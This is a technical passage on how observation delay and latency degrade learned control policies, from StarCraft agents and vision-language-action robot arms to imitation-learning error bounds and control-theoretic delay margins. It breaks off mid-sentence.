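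Fu and colleagues delayed each agent's information about enemies and teammates but not its information about itself. This is realistic, since a robot usually knows its own state sooner than anyone else's. But it meant that an agent could see its own current state alongside an enemy's position from two steps earlier, a combination that may never have occurred in training. Part of the Oracle's loss could come from such unfamiliar inputs.

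In the same paper, Fu and colleagues trained other teams with delay, using a method that reconstructs the current observation. Their results can be used to estimate how much of the Oracle's drop in win rate was avoidable. At a delay of two steps, the best of these teams won 85.2% of the Marine battles and 89.3% of the Hydralisk battles, close to what the Oracle won without delay. Nearly all of the Oracle's drop at two steps was therefore due to training without delay and testing with it. At eight steps, the best team won only 6.2% of the Hydralisk battles, so most of the Oracle's drop there could be due to the delay itself. The team could also have done badly because it had never trained with a delay that long.

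Random delays reduced the Oracle's performance less than fixed delays of similar size. It won 16.2% of the Stalker battles with random delays of three to nine steps, compared with 1.9% with a fixed delay of six. In the random setting, some information was less than six steps old, and some parts of the observation were not delayed at all.

### Robot models that learn by imitation

Many of the newest tests use vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Most VLAs learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but they have the same timing problem. A demonstration pairs each image with the movements that followed from that moment, so the model learns which movements suit the scene in the image. In deployment, the scene may change while the model computes its movements, just as it may for an agent trained in a simulator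 that waited for it. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that this computation takes about 100 milliseconds for $\pi_0$, a widely used VLA, on a consumer graphics card, and over 300 milliseconds for some other models. The drop in performance can again be split into a part due to delay and a part due to mismatch, measured by success rate instead of return.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALAGBENCH*, measured what this latency does to three published VLAs in simulation. They used four tasks in which a robot arm has to deal with a moving target:

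- **Release:** drop a package into a moving basket.
- **Set-down:** place a bowl on a moving plate.
- **Grasping:** pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet.
- **Drawer:** pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

The arm receives a command every 50 milliseconds. The researchers added latencies from 0 to 250 milliseconds (up to five steps) and ran 200 episodes for each condition.

For one of the models, $\pi_{0.5}$, a latency of 100 milliseconds cut success on set-down from 71.5% to 40.5% when the plate moved at 0.1 metres per second. Success on grasping at the same speed fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were nearly still, moving at 1 millimetre per second, a latency of 200 milliseconds changed success on each task by only a few percentage points.

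The models had learned from demonstrations in which the targets stood still, so a moving plate was unfamiliar to them. Even without latency, set-down success was 93.5% for the nearly still plate and 71.5% for the one moving at 0.1 metres per second. But unfamiliar motion evidently doesn't explain the whole problem, because latency also impaired DynamicVLA, a model trained on moving objects, which Wen and colleagues tested in a second simulator. A latency of 240 milliseconds didn't reduce its success on nearly still targets, but the target speed at which its success fell to one half dropped from 0.21 to 0.13 metres per second for release and from 0.080 to 0.047 for grasping.

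Wen and colleagues also tested a third model, MolmoAct2, on a real robot arm. With still targets, the arm succeeded in every trial at latencies of 267, 367 and 467 milliseconds. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres per second, the arm picked it up and delivered it in three of five trials at 267 milliseconds and in none at 467. Success fell as latency rose, as in the simulations, but five trials are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The experiment also has no measurement without latency, because the model needs about 209 milliseconds to compute.

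Zhu and colleagues report that success also fell markedly as latency increased for small pretrained policies in three simulated tasks: a swimmer, a walker and a car launch. They chose these tasks partly because latency degraded the policies' performance on them, so the result can't show how common such losses are.

### Separating old observations from pauses

Old observations explain only part of the drop from 71.5% to 40.5%. In that test, the arm stopped each time the model computed. A pause makes the observation older, because the plate keeps moving, but it also slows the arm. During release, pauses of 200 milliseconds reduced the arm's average approach speed by 34%, so it fell behind the basket.

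To separate the two effects, Wen and colleagues used the fact that a VLA produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one computation. Suppose the arm executes $H$ actions from each chunk and a computation takes $L$ steps. If the arm pauses, it executes the first action $L$ steps after the image, the next one $L+1$ steps after it, and so on. The average age of the observation is

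$$\bar s = \frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

In the tests, $H$ was 5, so the average age was two steps, or 100 milliseconds, even with no latency. Adding 100 milliseconds of latency doubled it to 200 milliseconds.

The arm can instead run asynchronously, carrying out earlier actions while the model computes the next ones. In the version that Wen and colleagues call lazy, the arm skips the first $L$ actions of the new chunk, because their time has already passed, and executes the next $H$. The average age of the observation is the same as with pauses, but the arm never stops, so any loss that remains under lazy execution can't come from pauses.

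The next table shows how often $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the moving-target stage of each task, as a percentage of the episodes that reached that stage. The figures combine all target speeds.

| Stage | No latency | 200 ms, arm pauses | 200 ms, arm keeps moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping: picking up the bowl | 85 | 73 | 73 |
| Set-down: placing the bowl on the plate | 90 | 65 | 67 |
| Release: package lands and stays in the basket | 80 | 58 | 69 |
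| Drawer: opening it by at least 1 cm | 66 | 48 | 63 |

Removing the pauses recovered none of the loss on grasping, so old observations caused all of it. Old observations also caused 23 of the 25 points lost on set-down. On release, old observations and pauses each caused about half the loss. On the drawer task, pauses caused almost all of it, because the hand has to keep up with the handle while pulling.

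Wen and colleagues also fitted an equation that treats latency as if it made the target faster. A target moving at speed $v$ is then as difficult as one moving at $\lambda v$ without latency, where

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{\bar s - \bar s_0}{\bar s_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}$$

Here $\bar s_0$ is the average age without latency, $I$ is the number of steps the arm pauses per chunk, and $a$ and $b$ measure how sensitive the task is to old observations and to pauses. For set-down with $\pi_{0.5}$, $a = 0.33$ and $b = 0.32$. With a latency of 100 milliseconds and pauses, the first fraction is 1 and the second is 2/5, so $\lambda = 1 + 0.33 + 0.13 = 1.46$. A plate moving at 0.1 metres per second is then as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 metres per second without latency or pauses. Old observations account for about 70% of that increase, so they probably caused most of the drop from 71.5% to 40.5%.

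For latencies left out of the fitting, the equation predicted the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. It works badly for another model, GR00T N1.7, where some of the fitted sensitivities are negative, which would mean that latency helped. That model succeeded in only 56% of set-down episodes with a nearly still plate and no latency, because it was sensitive to where the plate started. Such frequent failures for other reasons make the effect of delay hard to measure.

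Asynchronous execution can give the arm fresher information than the test without latency. With a latency of 50 milliseconds, the model can compute a new chunk at every step, which reduces the observation's average age from two steps to one. At a plate speed of 0.125 metres per second, this raised set-down success from 51.5% to 70.0%. "Zero latency" tests of such models therefore still include the delay that comes from executing several actions per image, and a performance loss measured against them leaves out the effect of that delay.

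### An arm that repeats its own movements

Old observations can do great harm even when only the robot moves. *HOMEWARD* (2026), by Lyu, Sun and colleagues, presents a method that helps a VLA after someone has moved its camera, by redrawing each image from the camera's original position. The redrawing takes about 0.2 seconds. To test whether this would matter on a real robot, they added a delay of 0.25 seconds, or five control steps, in two ways.

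In one test, the robot never waited, and the model received camera images and joint angles from five steps earlier. Success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points for VLAs without the redrawing method. For example, the success rate of $\pi_0$ on a set of long tasks fell from 44.9% to 13.4%. Success rates fell by 38 to 70 points for VLAs with the method, partly because they started higher.

In the other test, which used only VLAs with the redrawing method, the robot held still for 0.25 seconds at each computation. Success on the same tasks changed by −3.7 to +1.2 points. The delay was equally long, but the observation stayed current because the arm and most objects were still. Even when the camera drifted throughout the episode, including the pauses, holding still lowered success by at most 3.3 points.

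Lyu and colleagues attribute the large losses to the arm repeating movements it has just made, because a chunk computed from an old observation starts from a position the arm has already left. If the arm was 5 centimetres short of a cup five steps ago and has since covered that distance, the new chunk moves it another 5 centimetres. The delay-blind agent that pushed the cart three times made the same mistake.

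Lazy execution avoids most of this repetition by skipping the actions whose time has passed. In Wen and colleagues' tests with nearly still targets, $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 17 points on release and 11 on set-down under lazy execution at 250 milliseconds, the same delay that Lyu and colleagues used. With pauses, it stayed within two points of its success without latency. The comparison between the two papers is rough, because the tasks differed and all of Lyu and colleagues' tests used displaced cameras. But it suggests that mismatch caused much of the 15-to-48-point loss, and that a simple rule for where to start in the chunk could reduce that loss without new training.

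### What makes a task sensitive

Neither the number of steps nor the number of milliseconds predicts the loss. HalfCheetah failed at two steps, which were only 8 milliseconds. A VLA working on nearly still objects hardly suffered from a pause of four steps, or 200 milliseconds. For tasks with a moving target, it is more useful to compare the distance the target covers during the delay with the error that the task allows:

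$$\frac{\text{target speed} \times \text{delay}}{\text{permitted error}}$$

In set-down, the centre of the bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the centre of the plate. At 0.1 metres per second, the plate moves 2 centimetres during a 200-millisecond delay, which is two thirds of the permitted error. The basket in the release task is 12.2 centimetres wide, which allows an error of about 6 centimetres on either side of the centre, so the same movement is a third of the permitted error. At 1 millimetre per second, the target moves only 0.2 millimetres during the delay, which makes no difference to either task.

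The policy's own inaccuracy also uses up part of the permitted error. A policy that usually lands the bowl 2 centimetres off centre can tolerate much less delay than one that lands it within a few millimetres, even if both succeed nearly every time without delay. This may be why the win rate in the Marine battle collapsed at a delay of two steps. A team of five fighting six wins only if it makes few mistakes, and the Oracle lost 15% of these battles even with current information.

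The ratio works for plates and baskets because missing a plate doesn't make it move faster. The error after a delay is the distance the plate has moved, and the arm can often try again. In an unstable system, such as a balancing robot, an error grows while the agent waits, and a late correction can add to it. Losing a unit in StarCraft has a similar effect because the remaining units are then more likely to lose the next exchange.

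Instability also makes tests at only a few delays misleading. Cassie's reward was nearly unchanged at a delay of 5 milliseconds but fell at 10, so a developer who stopped at 5 would not have seen the fall. On the moving-target tasks, success fell gradually as latency or target speed increased, so a few measurements would have been enough to anticipate the decline.

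## Why losses grow with the delay, and when they grow faster and faster

Some of the losses in these tests grew gradually, and others came almost at once. The argument that losses accelerate, so that each extra step of delay costs more than the one before, has four premises:

1. The longer the delay, the further the world has moved from the state that the agent observes.
2. The further apart the two states are, the worse the policy's action is.
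3. Bad actions lead to states that training rarely visited, where the policy makes more mistakes.
4. The agent's corrections also arrive late, so they overshoot and create new errors.

Each premise holds only in some tasks. Losses can grow without accelerating, so even when a premise holds, it also matters whether it makes the loss grow faster than the delay.

### How far the state moves

Consider a number that changes by the rule $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + w(t)$, where $w(t)$ is random noise with variance 1. An agent that last observed $x$ some $d$ steps ago can predict that the old value has been multiplied by $a^d$, but it can't predict the noise that has arrived since. The variance of this unpredictable part is

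$$1 + a^2 + a^4 + \cdots + a^{2(d-1)}$$

| | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.8$ | 1 | 2.48 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| $a = 1$ | 1 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| $a = 1.2$ | 1 | 11.8 | 84.9 | no limit |

At $a = 0.8$, each disturbance shrinks by a fifth per step, so the staleness gap soon levels off as the delay grows. At $a = 1$, disturbances persist and add up steadily. At $a = 1.2$, each disturbance grows by a fifth per step, so the gap grows faster and faster. Only this last case makes the loss accelerate without the other premises.

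A delay-blind policy also loses reward because of changes that a better agent could have predicted. If a plate moves at constant speed, the gap between its observed and current positions is entirely predictable and grows in proportion to the delay. For repetitive motion, such as a walking gait or the alternating light, the gap between the observed and current states is small again when the delay is about one full cycle.

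Most physical systems can move only a limited distance in one step. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (Liotet, Maran and colleagues, 2022) calls an MDP time-Lipschitz with constant $L_T$ if the expected distance between one state and the next never exceeds $L_T$. The expected distance between states $d$ steps apart is then at most $d\,L_T$. The exploding number has no such constant, because its steps get larger as $x$ grows. A falling pole also accelerates at first, but it soon hits the floor and can't accelerate further.

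### How much the action changes

A policy $\pi$ is Lipschitz with constant $L_\pi$ if, for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$,

$$|\pi(s) - \pi(s')| \le L_\pi\,|s - s'|$$

If a policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, the same definition applies to the distance between the two distributions. The policy $u = -0.618x$ has a constant of 0.618, so an error of 2 in the observation causes an error of about 1.24 in the action.

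For most policies, the constant is only an upper limit. A robot arm may approach a cup the same way from a wide range of positions, in which case an old observation makes little difference to its action.

Other policies have no finite constant. In the balancing task, the policy can only push the cart left or right with full force, so two states on either side of the boundary between pushing left and pushing right lead to opposite actions, however close they are. A drone that can pass a tree on the left or the right has the same problem.

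Abrupt switching between actions doesn't necessarily make the average loss accelerate as the delay grows. While the gap between the old state and the current one is small, the chance that the switching boundary lies between them is roughly proportional to the gap, and so is the average error in the action. A balancing policy is especially prone to these errors because it keeps the pole close to the boundary for most of the episode. At long delays the error levels off, since the worst possible action is a push in the wrong direction.

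Smoother policies therefore lose less reward when observations are old, though they may collect less when observations are current. Liotet and colleagues trained their undelayed policies with SAC partly because earlier work had found that SAC learns smooth policies.

### Whether mistakes compound

The theory of compounding mistakes comes from imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's decisions from recorded examples. The program's predictions are actions, and each action changes what it observes next. This violates standard learning theory's assumption that predictions do not affect later examples (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

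*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitator's loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. If the imitator disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, its loss over an episode of $H$ steps is at most of order $\varepsilon H^2$, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021).

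To apply this bound to delay, take the undelayed policy as the expert and the same policy with old observations as its imitator. Until they first disagree, both produce the same episode. If each step is worth at most 1, a first mistake at step $t$ can cost at most the $H - t + 1$ steps that remain, so the expected loss is at most

$$\varepsilon H + \varepsilon (H-1) + \cdots + \varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

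With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 5 for an episode of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200.

The calculation assumes that the agent may earn nothing after its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the agent's inability to recover from a mistake. It also proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in every task, even if it can interact with the environment while learning. But in many tasks the agent can recover. If it does so within $r$ steps of each mistake, it loses only about $\varepsilon H r$.

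How fast the loss grows also depends on the reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that the standard analysis gives quadratic growth when rewards are dense, meaning that the total available reward grows with the number of steps. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the loss can't exceed the chance of making at least one mistake, which is at most $\varepsilon H$.

For discounted returns, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) derives a bound of

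$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{the average difference between the two policies}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The difference between the policies is the share of probability that they assign to different actions, averaged over the expert's states. According to *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the bound exceeds the largest loss that is possible at all once the policies differ by more than 1%. A robot with continuous motor commands easily passes this point. If its policy is deterministic, an old observation nearly always changes the command slightly, and this measure counts even a tiny change as complete disagreement.

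A more basic problem with using these results to predict acceleration is that $H$ is the length of the episode, not the delay. In an episode of fixed length, the bound grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Suppose one mistake causes a 100-step task to fail, and each step of delay adds 0.5 percentage points to the per-step chance of a mistake. The success rate is 100% without delay, 61% at one step of delay, 37% at two and 22% at three. Although mistakes compound over the episode, the first step of delay lowers the success rate the most.

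Compounding mistakes can make losses grow faster and faster with the delay only if the chance of a mistake rises faster than the delay. This could happen if mistakes took the agent into states where an old observation is more misleading.

### A test on and off the demonstrated path

*DelayOPSD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading old observations are in different states. It used SmolVLA, a VLA trained on demonstrations, on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm ran asynchronously at 20 steps per second, replanned every ten steps, and skipped the actions whose time had passed during the computation.

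The model computed its actions twice for each recorded moment, once from the image at the start of planning and once from the image at the moment when the new actions would take effect. The table gives the average squared difference between the two sets of actions, in normalised units and with the part due to the model's own randomness subtracted. Each entry is based on about 340 moments.

| Where the states came from | 1 step of delay | 5 steps | 10 steps |
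|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0023 | 0.0053 | 0.0051 |
| Delayed runs that succeeded | 0.0069 | 0.0285 | 0.0469 |
| Delayed runs that failed | 0.0338 | 0.1682 | 0.3721 |

At a delay of ten steps, the action gap was 9 times as large in successful delayed runs as on demonstrations, and 73 times as large in failed delayed runs. These differences are far larger than the statistical uncertainty. They are consistent with the premise that an old observation does more harm once the agent has left the states it trained on.

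The table gives less support to the idea that the gap grows faster and faster as the delay increases. In failed runs, the typical differences in action, found by taking square roots of the squared differences, are 0.18, 0.41 and 0.61. A tenfold increase in delay therefore made the typical difference only about three times as large.

The demonstrations are also an unusually easy comparison. SmolVLA was trained on them, and Kim and colleagues explain the small gaps by its ability to reproduce the demonstrated actions from either image. Some of the difference may therefore come from whether the model had memorised the scene, regardless of the delay. Runs without delay would have been a better baseline, but the measurement didn't include them.

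A related experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. Kim and colleagues retrained SmolVLA to allow for the delay, using states from three different sources. With a ten-step delay, its success rate was 70.2% after training on states from demonstrations, 75.5% with states from its own undelayed runs, and 78.7% with states from its delayed runs. Most of the improvement came from replacing the demonstrations with the model's own runs, but states that it reached because of the delay added about three more percentage points.

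Failure may also cause large action gaps instead of resulting from them. An arm that has knocked over a bowl is in an unfamiliar situation even if its observations are current. SmolVLA failed in 16.7% of episodes without delay and in 29.6% with a ten-step delay, so many of the failures with the delay would probably have happened without it.

Kim and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. They took episodes that the model had failed with a delay of ten steps, in scenes where it succeeded without delay. They restored the simulator to the states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each episode and let the model continue, either with the delay or without it. From the quarter point, it completed the task in 24.8% of cases without delay and 14.4% with it. Averaged over all three points, the rates were 10.4% and 6.8%, which implies that even without delay the model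 recovered from only about 3% of the states at the two later points.

All the continuations from an episode had the same number of steps, so having less time left does not explain why the later states were harder. Current observations helped early on but hardly at all after further mistakes. This is direct evidence that errors compound in these tasks, though it comes from one model and one delay length.

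### Corrections that arrive late

Overshooting can make losses accelerate even if the staleness gap grows steadily. In the earlier example of the drifting number, the best undelayed policy corrects 61.8% of the observed error, and its average cost has no upper limit at a delay of two steps. A gentler policy, which corrects only 30%, gets worse more gradually:

| Delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
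| Average cost of the gentler policy | 2.14 | 2.93 | 4.24 | 6.95 | 16.97 | no limit |
| Increase over the previous delay | | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.71 | 10.02 | |

The unseen noise adds exactly 1 to the variance with each step of delay, so the acceleration comes entirely from the late corrections. As the delay approaches the point where the system becomes unstable, the swings after each disturbance take longer to die out, so swings from more past disturbances add up.

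Losses grow faster and faster with the delay only if the agent's actions affect the error it is trying to correct, which they don't when an arm reaches for a moving plate. Because real motors have limited strength, an unstable robot ends up wobbling steadily or falling, and its losses stay finite.

When a pole or pendulum is near its upright position, a delayed agent corrects it late, and the gap between the state the agent observes and the current state grows faster and faster with the delay. Liotet says that the performance of standard algorithms on a pendulum task drops rapidly as the delay grows, partly because the upright position is unstable. Those agents were trained with the delay, however, so the drop doesn't show how fast a policy trained without it would fail.

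### Mathematical limits on the loss

Liotet and colleagues derived a bound on the loss from the growth of the staleness gap and the sensitivity of the policy. The bound applies to a delay-aware policy that imitates an undelayed one. This policy uses the augmented state to work out how likely each possible current state is, then acts as the undelayed policy would in a state drawn from those probabilities.

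Besides $L_\pi$ and $L_T$, the bound needs a constant $L_Q$, which limits how much the expected return can change when a single action changes by one unit. At a delay of $d$ steps, the loss compared with the undelayed policy is at most

$$\frac{2\,d\,L_T L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Two states that are both possible after the delay are on average at most $2dL_T$ apart. Multiplying this distance by $L_\pi$ bounds the difference in action, and multiplying that by $L_Q$ bounds the resulting loss of return. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ sums these losses over the discounted future. The bound is linear in $d$, so with these constants fixed, the loss of this delay-aware policy can't keep growing faster and faster indefinitely.

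The straight line is often far too high, because it counts all movement as if it were unpredictable. In a deterministic task, the delay-aware policy loses nothing, yet the bound still rises with every step. A second bound avoids this by using the uncertainty about the current state instead of its speed. In the version that Liotet gives in his thesis, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma} \times \text{the average standard deviation of the current state}$$

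where the standard deviation is the one that remains when the agent knows the augmented state.

Liotet also constructs a task in which every delayed policy loses at least the same expression with $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ in place of $\sqrt{2}$ (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14…). Nobody can therefore improve the second bound by more than a factor of 1.77 without further assumptions. The task is the drifting number, except that corrections carry no penalty and errors are penalized by their absolute value instead of their square. With all constants and the noise variance set to 1, the best possible policy loses $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ per step, which is 0.80 at a delay of one step, 1.78 at five and 2.52 at ten. Each extra step of delay adds less loss than the one before. With squared error, the same uncertainty would make each extra step add the same amount, so the shape of the curve depends on the penalty as well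 as the physics.

The same example shows how loose the bounds are. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of ten steps, the best policy's total discounted loss is 252, and the second bound is 447. The straight-line bound doesn't apply if corrections can be arbitrarily large, because then there is no limit on how fast the state can change. If no correction can exceed 5, the straight-line bound is at least 10,000, although corrections that large would almost never be needed.

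The existence of $L_Q$ is a further restriction. Liotet and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it:

$$\gamma L_P (1 + L_\pi) < 1$$

Here $L_P$ limits how much the next state changes when the current state or action changes by one unit. For the drifting number with the policy $u = -0.618x$, the condition requires a discount factor below 0.618, which is much lower than most developers use. The formula adds the effect of the correction to the effect of the error, even though the correction is meant to cancel the error. $L_Q$ can still exist when the condition fails, but its existence then needs a separate proof for the task.

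These bounds limit the cost of delay, because the policy allows for the age of its observations. For the cost of mismatch, Liotet compares a policy that assumes a fixed delay with one that knows the actual delay. If the assumed delay is zero and the actual delay is always $d$, the difference between their returns is at most

$$\frac{d\,L_T L_{\tilde Q} L_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound is also linear in the delay if $L_{\tilde Q}$ is fixed. But $L_{\tilde Q}$ measures how sensitive the mismatched policy's return is to a single action under the delay, and it can grow quickly with the delay in a system close to instability, where the effects of one bad action last a long time. The bound therefore doesn't rule out accelerating losses for a policy trained without delay. It is also loose, because in general it contains the sum of the assumed and actual delays. For a policy that assumes a delay of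 three steps and gets exactly three, the true difference is zero, but the bound is the same as for a mismatch of six steps.

### The shape of measured curves

Kim and colleagues tested two VLAs at every delay from zero to ten steps, or half a second. Neither model had trained for delay. They ran 2,000 episodes of the LIBERO tasks at each delay, with these success rates:

| Model | 0 steps | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
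|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.6 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 86.6 |
| SmolVLA | 83.4 | 80.7 | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 70.4 |

$\pi_{0.5}$ lost 3.3 percentage points over the first five steps of delay and 7.8 over the next five. The difference between these losses is about three times its standard error, so the acceleration is probably real. SmolVLA lost 5.7 points and then 7.3, which, given the number of episodes, is consistent with a loss that grows linearly with the delay.

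The two models did the same tasks with the same delays, so the motion of the objects can't explain why only one curve clearly bends. A likelier explanation is that $\pi_{0.5}$ started with more room for error. Suppose that a policy's misses follow a bell curve, that the task succeeds if the miss stays within a permitted error, and that every extra unit of delay shifts the misses by half a standard deviation in one direction. If the permitted error is two standard deviations, the success rates are:

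| Units of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 97.7 | 93.3 | 84.1 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 30.9 | 15.9 | 6.7 | 2.3 |

The error grows in exact proportion to the delay, but the success rate falls faster and faster until the policy fails half the time, after which the decline slows. The decline speeds up most for a policy that starts near 98% success and is steadier for one that starts near 83%.

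Under this model, the measured success rates correspond to shifts of 0.40 standard deviations at five steps and 0.87 at ten for $\pi_{0.5}$, and 0.21 and 0.43 for SmolVLA. For both, the shift is close to proportional to the delay, so most of the bend in the curve for $\pi_{0.5}$ could come from measuring performance by success rate. This is only an illustration, since real tasks have several stages and many ways to fail. But it shows that an accelerating loss of success is not by itself evidence that errors compound or that corrections overshoot.

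In another experiment in the same paper, losses grow fastest when the delay is short. Kim and colleagues tested small policies that also produce action chunks on 12 fast-moving levels of Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks. The table gives the percentage of episodes solved. The second row is for the same policies with real-time chunking, which steers each new chunk to agree with the actions the agent is already committed to.

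| Kinetix | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous execution | 91.5 | 76.4 | 70.7 | 58.2 | 49.0 |
| With real-time chunking | 92.1 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 61.1 |

With plain execution, the first step of delay reduced performance by 15.1 points, more than any later step. The policies replanned at every step for delays of zero and one, but only every two, three and four steps for delays of two, three and four. The first drop is therefore due to the delay alone, while the later ones combine older observations with less frequent planning. Averaged over all the actions in a chunk, the observations were 0, 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5 steps old in the five settings. Per step of this average age, the later losses are even smaller compared with the first.

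Real-time chunking recovered most of the first loss without giving the policy newer observations or retraining it, so much of that loss probably came from abrupt switching between consecutive chunks that followed conflicting plans. Once the chunks agreed, the successive losses were 2.8, 4.9, 9.7 and 13.6 points, so performance fell faster as the delay grew. Less frequent planning at longer delays may explain some of this acceleration.

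### When to expect acceleration

Losses are most likely to grow faster and faster with delay when the system is unstable, or when the policy's corrections bring it close to instability, because the errors then grow faster than the delay. This is also likely, at least at first, when a policy is judged by its success rate and seldom fails without delay, because the errors from short delays only reduce its margin for error. A hard deadline makes losses rise even more abruptly.

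There is little reason to expect losses to grow faster and faster with the delay in a stable system whose disturbances die out quickly. The same is true for a policy that already fails often or switches abruptly between plans, because the first step of delay can do the most harm.

Losses can't accelerate forever, because a success rate can't fall below zero and more delay does little further harm to a robot that already falls over. In the StarCraft battles of Fu and colleagues, one team lost nearly every battle at a delay of two steps, so a delay of four could lower its win rate only slightly further. In their task of covering landmarks, the loss also accelerated and then slowed down, but more gradually. Successive three-step increases in the delay lowered the reward by 4.5, 11.2, 11.1 and 7.3 points.

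A straight line through the first few measurements can therefore underestimate or overestimate the loss at longer delays. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a line through the success rates at zero and five steps predicts 91.0% at ten steps, but the actual rate was 86.6%. For plain execution on Kinetix, a line through the solve rates at zero and one step predicts 31.1% at four steps, but the actual rate was 49.0%.

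## How much delay a feedback loop can take before it becomes unstable

Suppose the water in a shower is 10 degrees too cold and takes three seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. Every second, the person in the shower turns the tap far enough to remove half of the error they feel. If the water arrived at once, the error would halve every second. With the three-second delay, the tap reaches the right setting after two seconds, but the water coming out is still cold, so the person keeps turning. When water of the right temperature arrives three seconds later, the tap is 12.5 degrees too hot. The person also corrects for the heat too late, turning the tap to 15 degrees too cold, and the next swing is even larger.

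A policy trained without observation delay can fail in the same way. The swings die out when the delay is short, but grow when it exceeds a certain threshold. For simple systems, control theory provides a way to calculate this threshold.

### Phase margin and delay margin

If we cut the loop open and feed in an error that varies as a sine wave, the policy reacts, the system moves, and a wave of corrections comes back to the cut. In a typical loop, the corrections are larger than the error at low frequencies and smaller at high ones. The two have equal amplitude at the crossover frequency, $\omega_c$.

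A correction that is exactly opposite to the error removes it. If the correction arrives half a cycle late, it has the same sign as the error and adds to it. At the crossover frequency, this late correction is just large enough to sustain the oscillation. The phase margin, $\varphi$, is the extra lag at crossover that would bring the total lag to half a cycle, or 180 degrees.

A delay of $\tau$ seconds makes a wave of frequency $\omega$ lag by an angle $\omega\tau$. The loop therefore reaches the edge of stability when $\omega_c\tau = \varphi$, which gives the delay margin, the largest extra delay that the loop can take:

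$$\text{delay margin} = \frac{\varphi \text{ in radians}}{\omega_c}$$

A feedback loop's delay margin is its phase margin in radians divided by its crossover frequency, the frequency at which error and correction have the same size. A phase margin of 60 degrees (1.047 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second therefore allow a delay of about 105 milliseconds. With the same phase margin, a loop that reacts ten times as fast allows only 10.5 milliseconds. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, the delay margin is the smallest of the resulting ratios, according to Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*.

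### How optimisation uses up the margin

The drifting number from the earlier examples follows the same rule as the shower tap, with noise added. With a policy that corrects a fraction $K$ of an error observed $d$ steps ago, it obeys

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - K\,x(t-d) + w(t)$$

Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, studied equations of this kind. The system is stable if and only if

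$$0 < K < 2\cos\left(\frac{\pi d}{2d+1}\right)$$

Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, extends this condition to systems with two state variables. The upper limit on $K$ is 2 without delay, 1 with a one-step delay, 0.618 with two steps, 0.445 with three, 0.347 with four and 0.285 with five. The person in the shower used $K = 0.5$ with a three-step delay, which is just over the limit of 0.445.

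The condition also follows from the phase margin. Error and correction have the same size at the frequency $\omega_c$ where $K = 2\sin(\omega_c/2)$, and the phase margin without delay is $\pi/2 - \omega_c/2$. A delay of $d$ steps uses up this margin when $d\,\omega_c = \pi/2 - \omega_c/2$, so $\omega_c = \pi/(2d+1)$. Substituting this frequency into the formula for $K$ gives the upper limit on $K$.

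The policy that is best without delay has $K = 0.618$, which is exactly the stability limit for a delay of two steps. This is why the number in the earlier example kept swinging between the same extremes. The policy's crossover frequency is 36 degrees per step, so each oscillation takes ten steps. The table compares this policy with two gentler ones.

| $K$ | Phase margin | Crossover, degrees per step | Delay margin, steps | Average cost without delay |
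|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 72.0° | 36.0 | 2.00 | 1.618 |
| 0.3 | 81.4° | 17.3 | 4.72 | 2.137 |
| 0.15 | 85.7° | 8.6 | 9.96 | 3.685 |

The policy with $K = 0.3$ stays stable at a delay of four steps, but its cost without delay is 32% higher. Halving $K$ again roughly doubles the delay margin and raises the cost to more than twice the minimum. The phase margin hardly changes, so nearly all of the extra delay margin comes from reacting more slowly.

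A stable loop can still perform badly. With a delay of four steps, the average cost of the policy with $K = 0.3$ is about eight times its cost without delay, so a developer would want to keep the actual delay well below the margin.

The undelayed optimum has so small a delay margin because the cost function takes no account of it. How small depends on the penalty for corrections. If each step costs $x^2 + r u^2$, the best undelayed policy has

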